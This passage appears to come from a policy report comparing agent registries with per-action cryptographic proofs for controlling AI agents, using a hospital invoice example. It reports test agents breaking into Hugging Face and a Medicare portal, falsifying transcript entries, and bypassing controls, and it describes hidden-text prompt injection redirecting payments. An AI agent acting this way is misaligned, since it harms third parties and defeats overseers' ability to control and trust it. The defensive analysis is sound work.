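METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the answers here are inferences from the published timelines.

A registry would almost certainly not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents never applied to join anything. They used logins that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, along with previously unknown security flaws. Requiring proof of possession for those logins would have made copies useless, which might have closed one route, but the flaws would have remained.

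If the agents' traffic had carried an identifier registered to OpenAI, Hugging Face might have traced it and called OpenAI by 13 July, instead of making the connection on 20 July. But the agents sent some of their traffic through a server rented by another company's customer, and an identifier attached at OpenAI might have been lost there. The names the agents invented for themselves on the message board would have been no substitute. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

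Separate identities would also have let OpenAI block agents individually, but many of its test runs shared one login until early July. Still, a lack of identification wasn't the main obstacle. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a test whose agents were already using an internal system as a message board, and the staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

The Medicare portal let the agent in through a flaw that required no account or password, so a credential check at the login page would have changed nothing. The delay is a different matter. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to parliament:

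| Period (Australian dates) | What happened | Length | Could a registry have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Neither the government nor OpenAI noticed the breach | 54 days | Probably not |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not reported it | 29 days | Yes, if sponsors had to report within a few days |
| 10 to 19 September | The news travelled from a public inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Slightly, with a direct contact |

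Nobody at the agency began to deal with the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw, and a better address wouldn't have changed that delay. With a three-day reporting deadline and a direct contact, the prime minister's office could have found out after about nine weeks instead of thirteen.

A government could impose that reporting deadline without any registry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself, in a statement about agents that took over a wiki, argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents. A registry could add one sanction by suspending a sponsor's other agents if the sponsor reports late.

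A registry would also have added little on liability, because OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' role in both incidents and nobody needs a record to identify the responsible company. An Australian task force is considering whether the breach was a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, told Reuters that governments should first enforce the laws they already have against computer intrusion.

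Both incidents also involved internal agents without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt can reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by more than a hundredfold. A credential for the public product would therefore have been poor evidence of how these agents would behave. A registry would have to include developers' internal tests to cover them, which is far more than a purchasing network could demand.

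### Proof for each action

The strongest alternative to vouching for agents is to check what they are about to do. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, points out that institutions already treat people this way. They don't monitor a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate authority.

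In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent has no power to carry out high-risk actions. It works as a courier, collecting evidence for a "hub" that decides. If the bank ran the hub, the glove company's invoice for 1,840 euros would go through four steps:

1. Declare. The agent asks the hub to pay the invoice. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the proofs it needs.
2. Collect. The agent asks each source for its proof. The source checks one fact and signs the answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
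3. Check. The hub verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure that no proof is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts, and refuses unless the rule allows the payment.
4. Pay and record. The hub pays the invoice or gives the agent a permission that works only for this payment. It stores the decision and the proofs in a log that reveals any later change.

The hospital might require these proofs:

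| Source | What it signs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing system | The hospital ordered these gloves at this price | Payment for goods that nobody ordered |
| Warehouse | The gloves have arrived | Payment for missing goods |
| Supplier register | This bank account belongs to the glove company | Payment to the fraudster in the hidden text |
| Payment ledger | Nobody has paid this invoice | A second payment |

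Because of the white type, the agent might believe that the glove company has changed banks, but the supplier register wouldn't sign for the fraudster's account. The ledger would also catch version 3's double payments. Neither result depends on which model the agent uses or how well it did in trials. This is an advantage over a credential, which rests on a prediction of how the agent will behave.

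### What the proofs cost and what they miss

All four sources have to be available. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available at once about 98% of the time, so about six of 300 invoices a day would have to wait. The hospital would also have to build and maintain the connections, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the cost may be too high for routine operations.

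A fraudster who gets a new account into the supplier register will also get a validly signed proof for it. Facts can also change after the check. Two runs of the agent might both ask about the same invoice before either has paid it. The ledger would correctly sign "unpaid" twice, and both runs could then pay. To prevent this, the hub should have the ledger reserve the invoice number before any payment is made.

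Another gap in the published examples is that the signed test results for a software release contain the request's identifier but not the name of the release. Unless the source looks up the request itself, an agent could ask for proof about one release and use it for another. Each proof for the hospital should therefore include the invoice number, amount and account, and the hub should compare them.

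Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can't verify whether an action serves its user's real goal. An agent that both orders and pays for goods could buy gloves that nobody needs, with a proper order, delivery and proof every time. Actions that aren't on the hospital's high-risk list get no check. The hub also controls only agents that go through it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face bypassed the controls, so this design would not have stopped them unless it had also cut off every other route.

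Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but no trial results. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a similar system, which distinguishes missing evidence from evidence against an action. If the ledger shows that the hospital has already paid, the system refuses. If the ledger doesn't respond, the system requests that proof again. The paper reports 2,730 trials on a local computer, many with deliberate faults. The full system let 120 actions through in its 390 trials, none of them harmful.

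A simpler system that checked live data against policy completed just as many, but allowed a harmful action when supposedly independent pieces of evidence came from one faulty source. The hospital would have this problem if its purchasing system and supplier register copied account details from the same database. He and Yu chose the faults themselves, so the trials show that the software works as designed but don't give a failure rate for real use.

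### Why use both

The hub can establish that an invoice is due, but not who is behind a thousand false requests. A credential identifies the sponsor responsible, so the network can bill it for the damage and the registry can shut out its other agents. The credential also covers the many small actions, such as price enquiries, for which four proofs would be excessive.

Proofs can in turn reduce the testing needed for registration. Suppose they stop nine out of ten wrong payments. An agent with a failure rate below 5% would then keep the rate of wrong payments that get through below the 0.5% limit for tier 3. A laboratory could support that failure rate with about 60 failure-free trials instead of 600. The registry would have to measure the share of wrong payments that the proofs stop, and it shouldn't count on that share against fraudsters, who will look for errors the proofs miss.

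The more familiar safeguard is to have a person approve every payment. NIST warns in its August post that this leads to "consent fatigue". Attackers already exploit a similar weakness by sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one. When an agent asks too often, its users learn to click "allow" without reading. Approving the hospital's 300 daily invoices at one minute each would take a clerk five hours, and the approvals would soon provide very little protection.

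With both systems in place, the hub could pay invoices that come with complete proofs from a credentialed agent and send only the exceptions to a person. If 2% of invoices lack a complete proof, that person would have six a day to review, few enough to read carefully. He and Yu also reserve their full procedure for consequential actions, but caution that even reading data can be consequential if it discloses something private.

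NIST also mentions reducing the number of requests by having a person approve a "flight plan" for the agent in advance. The hospital could approve a list of suppliers and amounts on Monday, and the agent would ask again only if it needed to depart from the list. An agent can also use a request to ask for a password, so the hospital's approval screen should have no password field. The screen should show the clerk the signed facts from the hub instead of the agent's account of why the payment is urgent.
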